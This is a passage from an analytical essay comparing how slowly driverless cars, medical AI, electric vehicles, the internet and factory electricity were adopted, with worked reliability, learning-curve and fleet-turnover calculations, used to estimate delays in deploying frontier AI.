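Self-driving cars are a closer test because they are AI systems and because developers spent most of the delay reducing how often a mostly working system failed. In 2004 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, offered a million dollars for a vehicle that could drive itself about 140 miles across the Mojave Desert. The best entry travelled a little over seven miles. In 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course. In 2007 six completed a 60-mile course through a mock town, where they had to obey traffic laws and deal with other cars.

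The first usable product, a fully driverless taxi service, came thirteen years after the 2007 contest in the mock town. A reasonable observer in 2007 might have expected one within a few years. Google started a project in 2009, hiring several veterans of the contests, and in 2015 one of its cars carried a blind man through Austin with nobody else on board. The project became the company Waymo, which began charging for rides near Phoenix in 2018, mostly with a backup driver at the wheel, and opened the fully driverless service to the public there in October 2020.

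Waymo's service has since grown, reaching 14 cities in September 2026, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. It had about 4,000 cars in October, and Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relays a report that the company wants five times as many within 14 months. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses state data to estimate that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, up 50% in a year. Its cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state that quarter, roughly 0.04% of all driving there, and carried no passenger for nearly half of that distance. Nineteen years after the mock town demonstration, driverless cars are a real business but still far from widely deployed.

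The need for regulatory approval explains little of the delay in deploying driverless cars before 2020. Arizona had welcomed them with very few rules, yet Waymo did not open its service there until 2020. Regulators have mattered more in California, where they allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2023 and approved a large expansion, to 18 counties, only in August 2026.

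### Why rare failures take so long to remove

Human drivers in the United States cause a little over one death for every 100 million miles driven. A driverless car therefore has to be extremely reliable just to match them, and proving that it does takes an enormous amount of driving.

Suppose the fatal crash rate of human drivers is *r* = 1.2 per 100 million miles. If a driverless car had exactly the same rate, the chance that it would cover *n* miles without a fatal crash is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the car is safer, its developer needs a record so clean that a car with the human rate would produce it less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives

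n = ln(20)/r ≈ 250 million miles.

This is the best case, in which the cars have no fatal crashes. By early 2020, Waymo's cars had driven about 20 million miles on public roads in eleven years. At its late-2026 pace, the company's California fleet alone would cover 250 million miles in under two years. Developers can learn sooner from minor collisions, which are much more common. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, but the state counts any contact, however slight. A low rate of minor collisions is encouraging, though it does not directly show that deaths are rare.

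Finding the failures is as slow as counting them. Suppose a car has 1,000 weaknesses, such as a mattress on the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and each causes a failure once every 10 million miles. Together they cause one failure every 10,000 miles. After a million miles of testing, engineers will have found only about 95 of them, and fixing those reduces the failure rate by less than 10%. Finding 90% of them would take about 23 million miles. In practice some weaknesses are much rarer than others, so progress slows once engineers have fixed the common ones. Simulation helps, and Waymo has simulated billions of miles, but a simulator contains only the situations that its designers knew to include or could generate.

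Waymo launched long before it had removed every failure, by limiting its cars to certain areas and giving them human support. In California in the third quarter of 2026, remote staff helped stopped cars almost 162,000 times, or about once every 200 miles. The company also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months that year. Such limits let a developer release a product earlier but slow its growth afterwards.

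A single serious failure can delay deployment by years. In October 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the service the following year.

### Whether frontier AI has the same problem

Frontier AI has the same gap between doing a task once and doing it reliably. If an AI agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes, it will finish a 100-step job without error only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%. A small improvement in reliability can therefore turn an impressive demonstration into a usable product, but until then the agent may be nearly worthless for long unsupervised work.

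But two differences make the gap easier to close for most uses of AI than for cars. Chatbots have so many users that a failure which occurs once in a million conversations will turn up many times a day, whereas Waymo needed years to encounter its rare cases. Most chatbot errors also do little harm, while a driving error can cause a collision that can't be undone. A programmer whose assistant suggests bad code can test it and discard it, which partly explains why coding assistants spread so fast.

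The advantage in numbers is smaller than it looks, because a wrong answer is often less obvious than a crash. A chatbot could give thousands of people the same bad advice about a drug interaction without any of them tracing the result back to it. Developers learn quickly from failures that users notice, such as code that doesn't run, and much more slowly from the rest.

### Approval of AI in medicine

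Errors in medicine can cause serious harm, and new medical products often need formal approval, so the delay for medical AI should be closer to that for mRNA vaccines than to that for office software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimates that diagnostic AI needs three to five more years before deployment after it matches experts in research settings.

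Screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, shows the kinds of problems that arise in those years. In 2016 researchers at Google published a system that matched eye specialists at spotting the disease in photographs. When nurses in Thai clinics later tried it, the system rejected about a fifth of their images as too poor to read, often because the rooms were badly lit. Slow internet connections caused further delays. These problems had not come up in the research, which used stored photographs.

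A smaller company, IDx, tested a different system on 900 patients in ordinary primary-care clinics, and in 2018 the FDA authorised it as the first AI to make a diagnosis without a specialist checking the result. American doctors got a standard billing code for such exams only in 2021. Even then, insurers were receiving just thousands of claims a year in a country with more than 35 million diabetics. The estimate of three to five years is therefore plausible as the time to a first product in clinics, but not as the time to wide deployment.

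Most medical AI takes an easier route. The FDA has cleared more than a thousand devices that use AI, mainly for reading scans, and most were cleared because the maker showed that the device was similar to an existing one. These devices usually assist a radiologist, who remains responsible for the diagnosis. A developer needs much stronger evidence for a device that works without a doctor.

Frontier models fit this system badly because regulators approve a particular product for a particular use, while developers replace their best models every few months. If a clinical trial takes three years, the model it tests will be several generations old by the time doctors can use it. The FDA now lets makers of AI devices get some future changes approved in advance, but swapping in an entirely new model would probably require new evidence. Similarly, Moderna could redesign the mRNA for its flu vaccine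 in days, but it still had to prove that the new product worked.

Patients can already photograph a mole and ask a general chatbot about it. The FDA regulates products according to what their makers intend them for, and developers generally don't sell general chatbots as diagnostic devices. The same model may therefore be available almost immediately for informal advice, but take several years to be used for diagnosis that a hospital will act on and an insurer will pay for.

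### Which uses of AI the precedent fits

The last stage for mRNA vaccines, from a convincing trial to wide use, is a fair precedent for uses of frontier AI in which a rare error does serious harm, nobody can easily catch it in time, and a regulator must give permission first. Diagnosis and prescribing without a doctor are examples. Drugs designed by AI are an almost exact match, because they have to go through the same trials as any other drug, however quickly a model finds them. For these uses, five years between first human tests and approval, as with the flu vaccine, is a more sensible starting estimate than the nine months of 2020. Governments could shorten this by paying for parallel trials, as they did in 2020, but trials of rare harms would still be slow.

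The precedent is a poor guide for drafting, translation, programming and most other office work. Users can start without anyone's permission, check the output themselves and keep whatever is good enough. Models already do much of this work usefully, so the remaining delay does not include anything like the decades biologists spent getting mRNA to work.

Many uses of AI agents lie between these groups. A firm that lets an agent pay suppliers or change its customer database needs no regulator's approval, but an occasional mistake could be expensive and hard to reverse. The firm will probably start within narrow limits, as Waymo did, by allowing only small payments and a restricted set of tasks and keeping an employee on call. How fast it loosens those limits depends on how often the agent fails and whether the firm's auditors and insurers accept the agent's record.

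## Building factories and replacing old equipment: electric vehicles

By 1900 electric cars worked well enough for daily use in cities, and anyone with the money could buy one. Yet at the end of 2025 only about 5% of the world's cars were electric. Most of that delay came from the cost of batteries, the time needed to build factories and chargers, and the long life of the cars already on the road. Reliability and regulatory approval, which held back driverless taxis and mRNA vaccines, explain little of it.

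### From 1900 to mass sales

Around 1900 roughly a third of American cars were electric. They were quiet and started without a hand crank, but they were slow, had a short range and needed a city's electricity supply. Petrol cars then improved faster. Ford introduced the Model T in 1908, and Cadillac replaced the crank with an electric starter in 1912. That year a basic petrol car cost about $650 and an electric roadster $1,750. American production of electric cars peaked at a few thousand a year, while Ford built more than 150,000 Model Ts in 1913. By the mid-1930s electric cars had almost disappeared.

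Electric cars returned in the 1990s, mainly because California ordered large carmakers to make 2% of their sales emission-free by 1998. General Motors began leasing its EV1 in 1996. The lead-acid battery weighed about half a tonne and gave the car a range of less than 100 miles. California weakened the rule, and GM stopped production after about 1,100 cars. It later took back and crushed most of them.

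Lithium-ion batteries store several times as much energy per kilogram as lead-acid ones, and electronics firms had already spent years improving them for laptops and camcorders. The Tesla Roadster of 2008 ran on almost 7,000 laptop-type cells and cost about $109,000. Nissan's Leaf, which went on sale in December 2010, cost less than a third as much but had an official range of only 73 miles.

Mass sales came a decade later. Electric cars rose from about 4% of new cars sold worldwide in 2020 to 25% in 2025, when people bought more than 20 million, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). These figures include plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine, but about 65% of the electric cars sold in 2025 ran on batteries alone. The worldwide share was 24% in the first half of 2026, and the agency's *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026)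 forecasts 29% for the full year.

Norway is furthest ahead. Electrive's *Norway’s EV share reaches 96.5% in June* (2026) reports that battery cars made up 97.6% of new cars there in the first half of 2026. Their share was 97.7% in November, according to *Gut 20.000 neue E-Autos* (2026). The trade site EVMagz puts their share of all Norwegian passenger cars at 32.4% early in the year. In the United States, the electric share of sales, including plug-in hybrids, has fallen to about 7%, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Hybrid sales rise while battery electric sales remain lower* (2026). The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), estimates that 2.4% of American vehicles in operation are electric.

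| | Electric share of new cars | Electric share of cars on the road |
|---|---|---|
| World | 24% (first half of 2026) | About 5% (end of 2025) |
| China | Almost 55% (2025) | About 13% (end of 2025) |
| Norway, battery cars only | 97.6% (first half of 2026) | 32.4% (early 2026) |
| United States, including light trucks | About 7% (second quarter of 2026) | 2.4% (third quarter of 2025) |

### Cost

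In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time a factory's total output doubled. Economists have since found the same pattern for many manufactured goods and call it a learning curve. In its standard form, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative output:

C(x) = C₀ (x/x₀)^(−b)

- *x* is the number of units that producers have ever made.
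- *C₀* is the unit cost at the point when that total was *x₀*.
- *b* determines how quickly the cost falls.

Doubling *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so each doubling cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate. A learning rate of 20% corresponds to *b* ≈ 0.32. For lithium-ion cells, earlier estimates had a mean of 20.7% and a median of 19.0%, and *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (2020) gives a figure between the two.

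The research firm BloombergNEF has tracked the price of complete battery packs since 2010. Its transport analyst McKerracher, in *New Record Lows for Battery Prices*, reports a fall from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025. A 60-kilowatt-hour pack, enough for a mid-sized car, therefore went from about $88,000 to $6,500. At a learning rate of 20%, the number of doublings *n* needed for such a fall satisfies 0.8^n = 108/1,474, which gives

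n = ln(13.6)/ln(1.25) ≈ 11.7,

or growth in cumulative output of about 3,300 times. The number of electric cars in the world grew from about 17,000 in 2010 to about 80 million in 2025, or roughly 4,700 times, so the formula fits quite well if only car batteries count. But makers of laptops and phones had already bought huge numbers of lithium-ion cells by 2010. Total output of those cells has grown much less since then, and on that count each doubling cut the price by well over 20%. A learning rate means little unless its author states which output it refers to.

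The formula also doesn't specify when costs will fall, because that depends on how fast output grows. If output grows by 50% a year, cumulative output doubles about every 1.7 years, and a 20% learning rate cuts costs by 12% a year. If output grows by 10% a year, doubling takes seven years and costs fall by only 3% a year. Batteries therefore become cheap only after people have bought many expensive ones. Buyers of electronics, wealthy motorists and governments paid for the early doublings. The EV1 didn't benefit in this way because its main battery technology was already mature. Petrol cars had gone down their own learning curve decades earlier, so electric cars had to catch up with a cheap, well-developed rival.

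It is harder to establish whether production itself causes the fall in cost. Under the formula, costs fall by a constant percentage each year when output grows at a steady rate, but steady progress in research would produce the same pattern. The 2020 study compared lithium-ion prices with the year, the cumulative size of the market and the number of patents, all of which rose together. The distinction matters for policy because subsidising sales lowers future costs only to the extent that producers learn to make batteries more cheaply by making more of them.

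Materials also limit how far costs can fall. *How quickly can sodium-ion learn?* (2024) therefore gives each material in a battery a separate learning curve with a price floor. Lithium prices more than doubled between early 2025 and early 2026, though the IEA notes that they were still about 70% below their 2022 peak. Average pack prices rose 5% in 2026 to $117 per kilowatt-hour, from a restated 2025 figure of $111, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). That was the second annual rise since 2010.

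Electric cars contributed little to the rise in battery prices. Kothari reports in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that the price of their packs rose 2% to $104, while the price of packs for stationary storage rose 23%. Prices ranged from $88 in China to $145 in North America, where tariffs and a shift to local production raised them by 16%. BloombergNEF still expects prices to fall over the next five to ten years, though more slowly than before.

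### Chargers, grid connections and battery plants

A petrol car bought in 2010 could use filling stations that oil companies had built over a century. Electric cars needed chargers, which investors had little reason to install while few people owned the cars. In the third quarter of 2025, American firms and public bodies added only one public charging port for every 30 new electric vehicles, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation. The Alliance represents carmakers, which would like others to pay for chargers. Its ratio also overstates the shortage, because most owners charge at home. Charging is harder for drivers without a private parking space. In Japan, where many people live in apartments, the IEA lists this difficulty as one reason electric cars are still less than 3% of sales.

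Fast chargers also need high-capacity grid connections. A motorway site with ten 150-kilowatt chargers can draw 1.5 megawatts, about the average demand of a thousand American homes. The chargers take weeks to install, but the utility may take more than a year to supply a transformer and lay cables.

Battery plants take even longer. Tesla broke ground on its Nevada factory in 2014 and started making cells there in January 2017. The Swedish company Northvolt produced its first cell at its main plant in 2021, but struggled to raise output and went bankrupt in 2025. So a completed building is a poor guide to how many usable batteries a new manufacturer will deliver.

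China began earlier and on a larger scale. It built almost 75% of the nearly 22 million electric cars produced worldwide in 2025, according to the IEA, and its manufacturers' costs are about 35% lower than those in advanced economies. Once those factories existed, other countries could avoid much of the delay by importing. In the Philippines, electric cars rose from a negligible share of sales to almost 10% in a single year, mostly through Chinese imports. The delay in building factories for a physical technology is therefore longest for the first countries to adopt it and can be short for later ones that allow imports.

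### Waiting for old cars to wear out

Even when every new car is electric, most cars on the road may not be. *Does car sharing reduce greenhouse gas emissions?* (2019) uses a lifetime of about 15 years for a private car, the average of existing estimates. Few owners will scrap a working five-year-old car just because a better one is available.

Suppose the number of cars is constant and every car lasts exactly 15 years. One-fifteenth of the fleet is then replaced each year, and the electric share of the fleet equals the average electric share of sales over the previous 15 years. Suppose also that the electric share of sales rises evenly from 0 to 100% over 20 years.

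In year 10, half of new cars are electric. The electric share of sales averaged 25% over the previous ten years and was zero in the five years before that, so the electric share of the fleet is (10 × 25% + 5 × 0%)/15, or about 17%. In year 20, all new cars are electric. The electric share of sales rose from 25% to 100% over the previous 15 years, averaging 62.5%, so 62.5% of the fleet is electric.

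| Year | Electric share of sales | Electric share of fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 4% |
| 10 | 50% | 17% |
| 15 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 20 | 100% | 62.5% |
| 25 | 100% | 83% |
| 35 | 100% | 100% |

Electric cars pass 50% of sales in year 10 and 50% of the fleet midway through year 18, a gap of 7.5 years, or half the life of a car. Even if all buyers switched to electric cars immediately, the fleet would take 7.5 years to become 50% electric and 15 years to become 100% electric.

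Cars fail at different ages rather than all at 15. *Unused power surge compromises U.S. road vehicles sustainability* (2026) models the chance that a car survives to age *a* as exp(−(a/λ)^3.6), where *λ* depends on the average lifetime. For an average of 15 years, *λ* is about 16.6, so 85% of cars survive to age 10, half to age 15 and 14% to age 20. With this pattern, the electric share of the fleet in year 20 is 59% instead of 62.5%, and about 2% of the fleet still runs on petrol in year 35. The model also accounts for the increase in car lifetimes, which slows replacement further.

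The simple example matches the world figures well. Electric cars made up 25% of sales and 5% of the fleet in 2025, close to year 5 in the table. Their share of sales has risen by about four percentage points a year since 2020, compared with five in the example. In China, their share of the fleet is lower than would be expected from their share of sales, because the sales share rose by about ten points a year between 2020 and 2024 and the fleet has had little time to catch up.

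Norway is further behind the example than China, partly because it replaces cars slowly. It has about 2.94 million passenger cars, and buyers registered 73,403 new ones in the first half of 2026. At that pace, replacing the whole fleet would take 20 years. Seven in ten Norwegian cars still ran on petrol or diesel in mid-2026, and replacing those would take about 14 more years even if every new car were electric.

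### What policy and price can change

Buyers in Norway and the United States can choose many of the same electric models, so technology explains little of the gap in electric car adoption between the two countries. Norway taxed petrol cars heavily for decades and exempted electric ones from most of those taxes. It is now withdrawing the main purchase-tax exemption, which will end in 2028. The United States instead gave buyers tax credits, which it ended on 30 September 2025. Battery cars reached a record 12% of American sales that month and fell to 6% in the first half of 2026. The fall overstates the lasting effect because some buyers bought early to beat the deadline, but 6% was also lower than the 7% share a year earlier.

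Sales responded just as sharply elsewhere. In New Zealand, they fell by 70% in 2024 after the government removed a discount for clean cars. Türkiye taxed battery cars at 10% and conventional ones at 45–80%, which helped raise electric cars' share of sales from just over 1% in 2022 to more than 20% in 2025. When the government raised the tax to 25% on some battery models, sales dipped for a few months and then recovered, perhaps because more domestic models had become available. Smaller incentives can be enough where electric cars are cheap enough. In Viet Nam, nearly 40% of new cars were electric in 2025, most of them small models from the local maker VinFast, which buyers could register without a fee.

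Governments can therefore move the sales share by tens of percentage points within a few years, in either direction. The fleet changes far more slowly, because people bought most of the cars in it under earlier policies. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017) notes that cars leave the road through accidents, failures and decisions to scrap them, and their survival rate determines how fast a fleet can physically change. Decisions to scrap are the easiest of these to influence. China paid 20,000 yuan (about $2,750) to people who replaced an older car with an electric one, and 15,000 yuan if the new car was conventional. The scheme drew 11.5 million applications in 2025. Some of those owners would have replaced their cars that year anyway, so how much the scheme shortened the average car's life is unclear.

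Without a policy as strong as Norway's, replacing existing cars with electric ones takes a long time. The IEA projects that electric cars will make up around 50% of world car sales in 2035. It also projects that the total number of electric vehicles, excluding two- and three-wheelers, could reach 510 million by then, about a third of the number of cars on the road today.

### Other energy technologies

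New kinds of car are not unusually slow to spread compared with other large, durable equipment. In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, a review for the UK Energy Research Centre, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) traced 13 technologies from invention to "widespread commercialisation". They counted from the first laboratory test of a prototype to the year when the number in use first reached 20% of its peak, or of its latest level if it was still growing. The median time was 32 years, and the range was 20 to 69.

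| Type of technology | Examples | Median years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation | Nuclear power, wind, solar | 43 |
| New kinds of consumer product | Video recorders, cash machines | 35.5 |
| Replacements for existing products | LCD televisions, LED bulbs | 27 |

Power stations last for decades, which would explain why new types spread slowly, though Gross and colleagues say their data cannot confirm this. Replacement products may spread faster because people already want the service and much of the supporting equipment exists. Electric cars replace an existing product and can use existing roads and dealers, but they need new chargers, so a forecaster could reasonably place them between the two groups of consumer products.

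The endpoint produces some odd results. The petrol car has the longest delay, 69 years, because the number of American cars kept growing until it reached 258 million in 2014, and the country did not pass 20% of that figure until 1954. By then the car had dominated American transport for decades. LED bulbs have the opposite problem, because the review gives them 24 years even though they made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes in 2016 and were still spreading. The sample also includes only technologies that succeeded.

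The 32-year total includes the years of development before a product goes on sale. Lithium-ion batteries for consumer goods took 12 years to get from invention in 1979 to the market in 1991, and another 15 to reach the 20% mark in 2006. Across all 13 technologies, the median time from market introduction to that mark was 18 years, with a range of 8 to 46. For a machine that customers can already buy, 18 years is a better starting estimate than 32.

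### Robots and other AI that needs new machines

Electric cars are a useful precedent for robots, because a robot company also has to build factories, secure parts and reduce the cost of each machine. General Motors installed the first industrial robot in 1961, and by 2024 the world's factories had about 4.7 million. Much of that delay occurred because most robots could only repeat fixed movements. Better AI might remove that limit, but companies would still have to manufacture the robots.

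If the world started with 17,000 capable humanoid robots and their number grew as fast as that of electric cars did after 2010, there would be about 80 million robots after 15 years. If each worked 140 hours a week, they would do as many hours of work as 280 million people on a 40-hour week, or about 8% of a world workforce of roughly 3.6 billion. A forecaster who expects robots to do most physical work within 15 years of their first useful models must therefore explain why robot production would grow much faster than electric car production did.

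Humanoid robots could plausibly spread faster than electric cars did. A humanoid robot contains far less material than a car, and existing car plants could make some of the parts. Buyers would also have a stronger motive to get a robot that saved them several workers' wages than motorists have to get an electric car. Robots might also help to build robot factories. But electric cars had generous subsidies and a car industry that already knew how to build everything except the battery and motor.

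Waiting for old equipment to wear out will delay robots in some workplaces more than in others. The owner of a warehouse where people pick goods by hand has no old machines to replace, and can buy robots as soon as they are profitable. A car plant with a working automated line may keep it for another ten years. The 15-year calculation also applies to self-driving technology if it comes only with new private cars. It matters less for driverless taxis, because each can cover many times the mileage of a private car. It hardly matters if a software update can make existing cars drive themselves.

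For other AI, the delay depends on whether it has to control a machine or only needs the machine's output. A program that reads X-rays can work with images from an old scanner, but one that operates a crane needs suitable motors and sensors, so the owner may have to buy a new crane first. Most office users need no new equipment, because they can use a chatbot or a coding assistant on the laptop or phone they already own. These tools run on chips in data centres, which millions of users share. A 15-year replacement cycle is therefore a reasonable guide to how soon AI will control most of the world's cranes, tractors and lorries, but a poor one to how soon an accountant will start using it.

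## Building networks and reorganising work: the internet and factory electricity

The internet is the clearest case of a technology that depended on building a network first. The computers, connections and browsers that office workers use to reach a chatbot took decades to put in place. The need to reorganise work can also cause delay. Many factory owners had electric motors for years before they rearranged their buildings and work to get much out of them.

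### What the internet waited for

In October 1969 a computer in Los Angeles sent the first message over ARPANET to another near San Francisco. DARPA, then called ARPA, paid for this packet network, which cut messages into small pieces, sent them separately and reassembled them at the other end. Only universities and laboratories with large computers could join, and in 1981 the network still had only about 200 machines.

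Other packet networks followed, each with its own rules, so computers on different networks could not exchange data. DARPA began work on this problem in 1973, as Cerf recounts in *A Brief History of the Internet & Related Networks*. This work produced TCP/IP, a common set of rules for addressing and delivering packets across different networks. ARPANET switched to it in 1983, according to Living Internet.

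Researchers could now exchange email and files widely, but most households had no computer and would have found little to read online. In 1991, the British computer scientist Tim Berners-Lee released the World Wide Web, a system of linked pages, to the public. Mosaic followed in 1993, a browser that showed pictures beside the text and needed no typed commands.

Government policy held back commercial use for a few more years. The National Science Foundation ran the main long-distance network in the United States, NSFNET, and barred most commercial traffic from it. Companies began selling internet access around 1990, but the last restrictions ended only when the foundation closed NSFNET in 1995, according to Wikipedia's *History of the Internet*.

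Households could then dial in over the telephone lines that almost all of them already had. At a typical mid-1990s speed, a three-megabyte song took about 14 minutes to download. Faster connections required cable and telephone companies to upgrade their networks, and the share of American adults with broadband at home did not pass half until 2008.

The lag depends heavily on which of these events starts the clock.

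| Starting event | Year | Years until half of US households were online (2001) | Years until 70% were (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ARPANET message | 1969 | 32 | 41 |
| Common protocols | 1983 | 18 | 27 |
| Public release of the Web | 1991 | 10 | 19 |
| End of limits on commercial traffic | 1995 | 6 | 15 |

Half of the world's people were online by around 2019, fifty years after the first message in 1969. The last two rows are the fairest comparison with ChatGPT, because ChatGPT was a finished product that the public could use from its first day. Counting the internet from 1969 is more like counting AI from the perceptron, an early neural network from the late 1950s.

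### Why a network starts slowly

Email is worth more to each user when more people have it, which economists call a network effect. Among *n* users there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten users can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950.

Suppose that a connection is worth $1 a month to each user for every 1% of the population already online. It costs $10 a month for people who already own a computer and know how to use it, and up to $60 for those who have to buy one and learn, with everyone else spread evenly in between. If a share *s* of people is online, a connection is worth 100*s* dollars, and the share of people for whom it is worth the cost is

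(100s − 10)/50 = 2s − 0.2.

With 10% of people online, a connection is worth $10, which almost nobody will pay, so users drop out. With 30% online, it is worth $30 and 40% of people want it, so the network grows. The critical mass, above which the network grows, is 20%. Below that, it shrinks unless somebody subsidises it.

The Web mattered so much because it gave people a reason to get connected before their friends did. Suppose its pages are worth $11 a month to a user even if nobody else is connected. The share of people who want a connection becomes 2*s* + 0.02, where *s* is the share already connected. If people respond each year to the previous year's share, use rises from zero to 2%, 6% and 14% in the first three years, then to 30%, 62% and 100% in the next three.

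The example wrongly treats all contacts as equally valuable. Email was useful on ARPANET when the network had only a few thousand users, because those users were one another's colleagues. Public money also supported the network while it was small, and *Brief History of the Internet* (Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, 1997) describes the internet as one of the most successful examples of sustained investment in research. The network grew quickly in percentage terms, but it started so small that most people didn't notice. The number of connected computers doubled about every eleven months from 1981 until it passed a million in 1992.

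### Connected firms that worked as before

American firms connected to the internet quickly once they could. In *Digital Dispersion*, Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein distinguished basic uses of the internet, such as email and browsing ("participation"), from uses that change how a business runs, such as linking its stock records to its suppliers ("enhancement"). At the end of 2000, 88.6% of American businesses with at least 100 employees had reached participation, according to Inman (2004). Only about one in eight had reached enhancement.

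Location explains some of the difference. The San Francisco Fed's *City or Country* (2004) found that advanced uses spread fastest in large cities, mostly because industries that rely on the internet are concentrated there. But a firm in any city could buy a connection in 2000, and most large firms had one. They had not yet rebuilt their ordering, stock control and customer service around it.

### Four ways to use an electric motor

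The economic historian Paul David made the best-known argument about this kind of delay in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about electricity, and that its gains arrived a generation later, after owners had redesigned their factories.

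Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the steam-powered factories that had to be redesigned for electricity. One large engine turned metal shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines below. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. The machines stood in rows parallel to the shafts, even when the work called for a different order.

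Owners replaced this system in four overlapping steps:

1. *One large motor.* From the 1880s some owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Connecticut a single motor drove 1,200 looms. This gave the mill access to cheap water power from a dam upriver, but the work inside did not change.
2. *A motor for each group of machines.* In the 1890s General Electric divided its own plant in Schenectady among 43 motors, each turning a short shaft. A department could now run while the rest of the plant stood still. Such systems typically used 20–25% less coal, which sounds impressive until one learns that fuel was at most about 3% of production costs.
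3. *A motor for each machine.* Without shafts, owners could place machines in the order of the work and use overhead cranes anywhere in the building. Manufacturers often reported 20–30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers.
4. *New buildings and workflows.* Roofs no longer had to hold up heavy shafts, so factories could be lighter and have a single storey, with materials moving steadily from one end to the other.

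By 1904 most engineers expected individual motors to become standard for large machines. Converting was still expensive, because each motor had to be large enough for its machine's heaviest load, and a workshop's individual motors therefore needed a total capacity five to seven times that of one shared motor. Toolmakers also had to redesign machines they had built for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range. In 1926 a General Electric engineer still recommended shared motors for many purposes. One shoe factory in Maine kept its old shafts, turned by an electric motor, until 1962.

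### When the gains came

The horsepower figures in Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* show what share of the power for driving machinery came from electric motors. The growth rates below are calculated from the same work's index of output per hour.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive capacity | Growth in output per hour over the previous decade |
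|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 2.4% a year |
| 1899 | 5% | 1.4% a year |
| 1909 | 25% | 1.3% a year |
| 1919 | 53% | 1.1% a year |
| 1929 | 78% | 5.6% a year |

Electric motors first drove factory machinery in about 1883, so they took roughly 35 years to supply half of the power. In all that time productivity growth did not rise. It then jumped in the decade when individual motors became the usual arrangement. (The 78% for 1929 somewhat exaggerates how many machines had gone electric, because individual motors needed so much spare capacity.)

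Electricity was probably not the only cause of the jump in productivity. David's 1990 paper attributed only about half of the acceleration to the spread of motors. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that productivity accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause. They also found that industries which electrified more made better use of their capital. But war and then new laws had cut off mass immigration from Europe, and hourly industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50–70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, which gave owners a strong reason to economise on labour.

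There is also a dispute about what held electrification back before 1919. If the main obstacle was the supply of power, the case is a poor guide to AI, which most firms can buy today. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, and many small firms could not afford a generator. By 1919 utilities supplied 57%, at falling prices. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, supports this explanation. It found that factories that electrified raised output and productivity relative to those that did not, and it suggests that problems with electricity transmission and finance caused the delays. So at least some factories gained well before the gains appeared in national figures.

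David and Wright accept that supply mattered but think it explains only part of the delay. Owners also kept old plants because scrapping a building that still worked was unprofitable. The horsepower figures suggest that both explanations are probably right, but for different decades. Between 1899 and 1909, American factories added about 4.1 million horsepower of electric motors but 4.6 million of engines and water wheels that drove machinery directly. Owners were still choosing steam even when they expanded. In the next decade, electric capacity grew by 11 million horsepower while direct drive barely changed, which is consistent with new plants being electric and old ones staying in use. Direct drive did not fall until the 1920s, when it dropped by about a third.

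### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can make a technology look useless just when firms are investing in it most, as Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) explain in *The Productivity J-Curve*. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to retrain staff, write software and redesign procedures. Accountants and national statisticians record what this complementary investment costs, but mostly don't count the valuable result as an asset.

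A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. Ten of them spend two years redesigning the firm's procedures instead of making goods. Their work creates better procedures worth $2 million, which earn an extra $400,000 a year from the third year.

| Year | Recorded output | Unrecorded investment | Recorded output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $0 | $100,000 |
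| 1 | $9 million | $1 million | $90,000 |
| 2 | $9 million | $1 million | $90,000 |
| 3 | $10.4 million | $0 | $104,000 |

Recorded productivity falls by 10% in the first year and rises by almost 16% in the third. Yet if $400,000 is a normal yearly return on a $2 million asset, allowing for wear, the firm was equally efficient throughout. It gave up some output for two years and collected the return later. Recorded productivity therefore follows a rough J shape over time, dipping and then climbing above its starting point.

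For a whole economy and one type of capital, the error in annual productivity growth is

true growth − measured growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K).

- *λ/z* is the full value created per dollar of recorded investment. A value of 4 means that each dollar spent on equipment comes with $3 of unrecorded work.
- *zI/Y* is recorded investment as a share of output.
- *g_I* and *g_K* are the growth rates of investment and of the capital stock.

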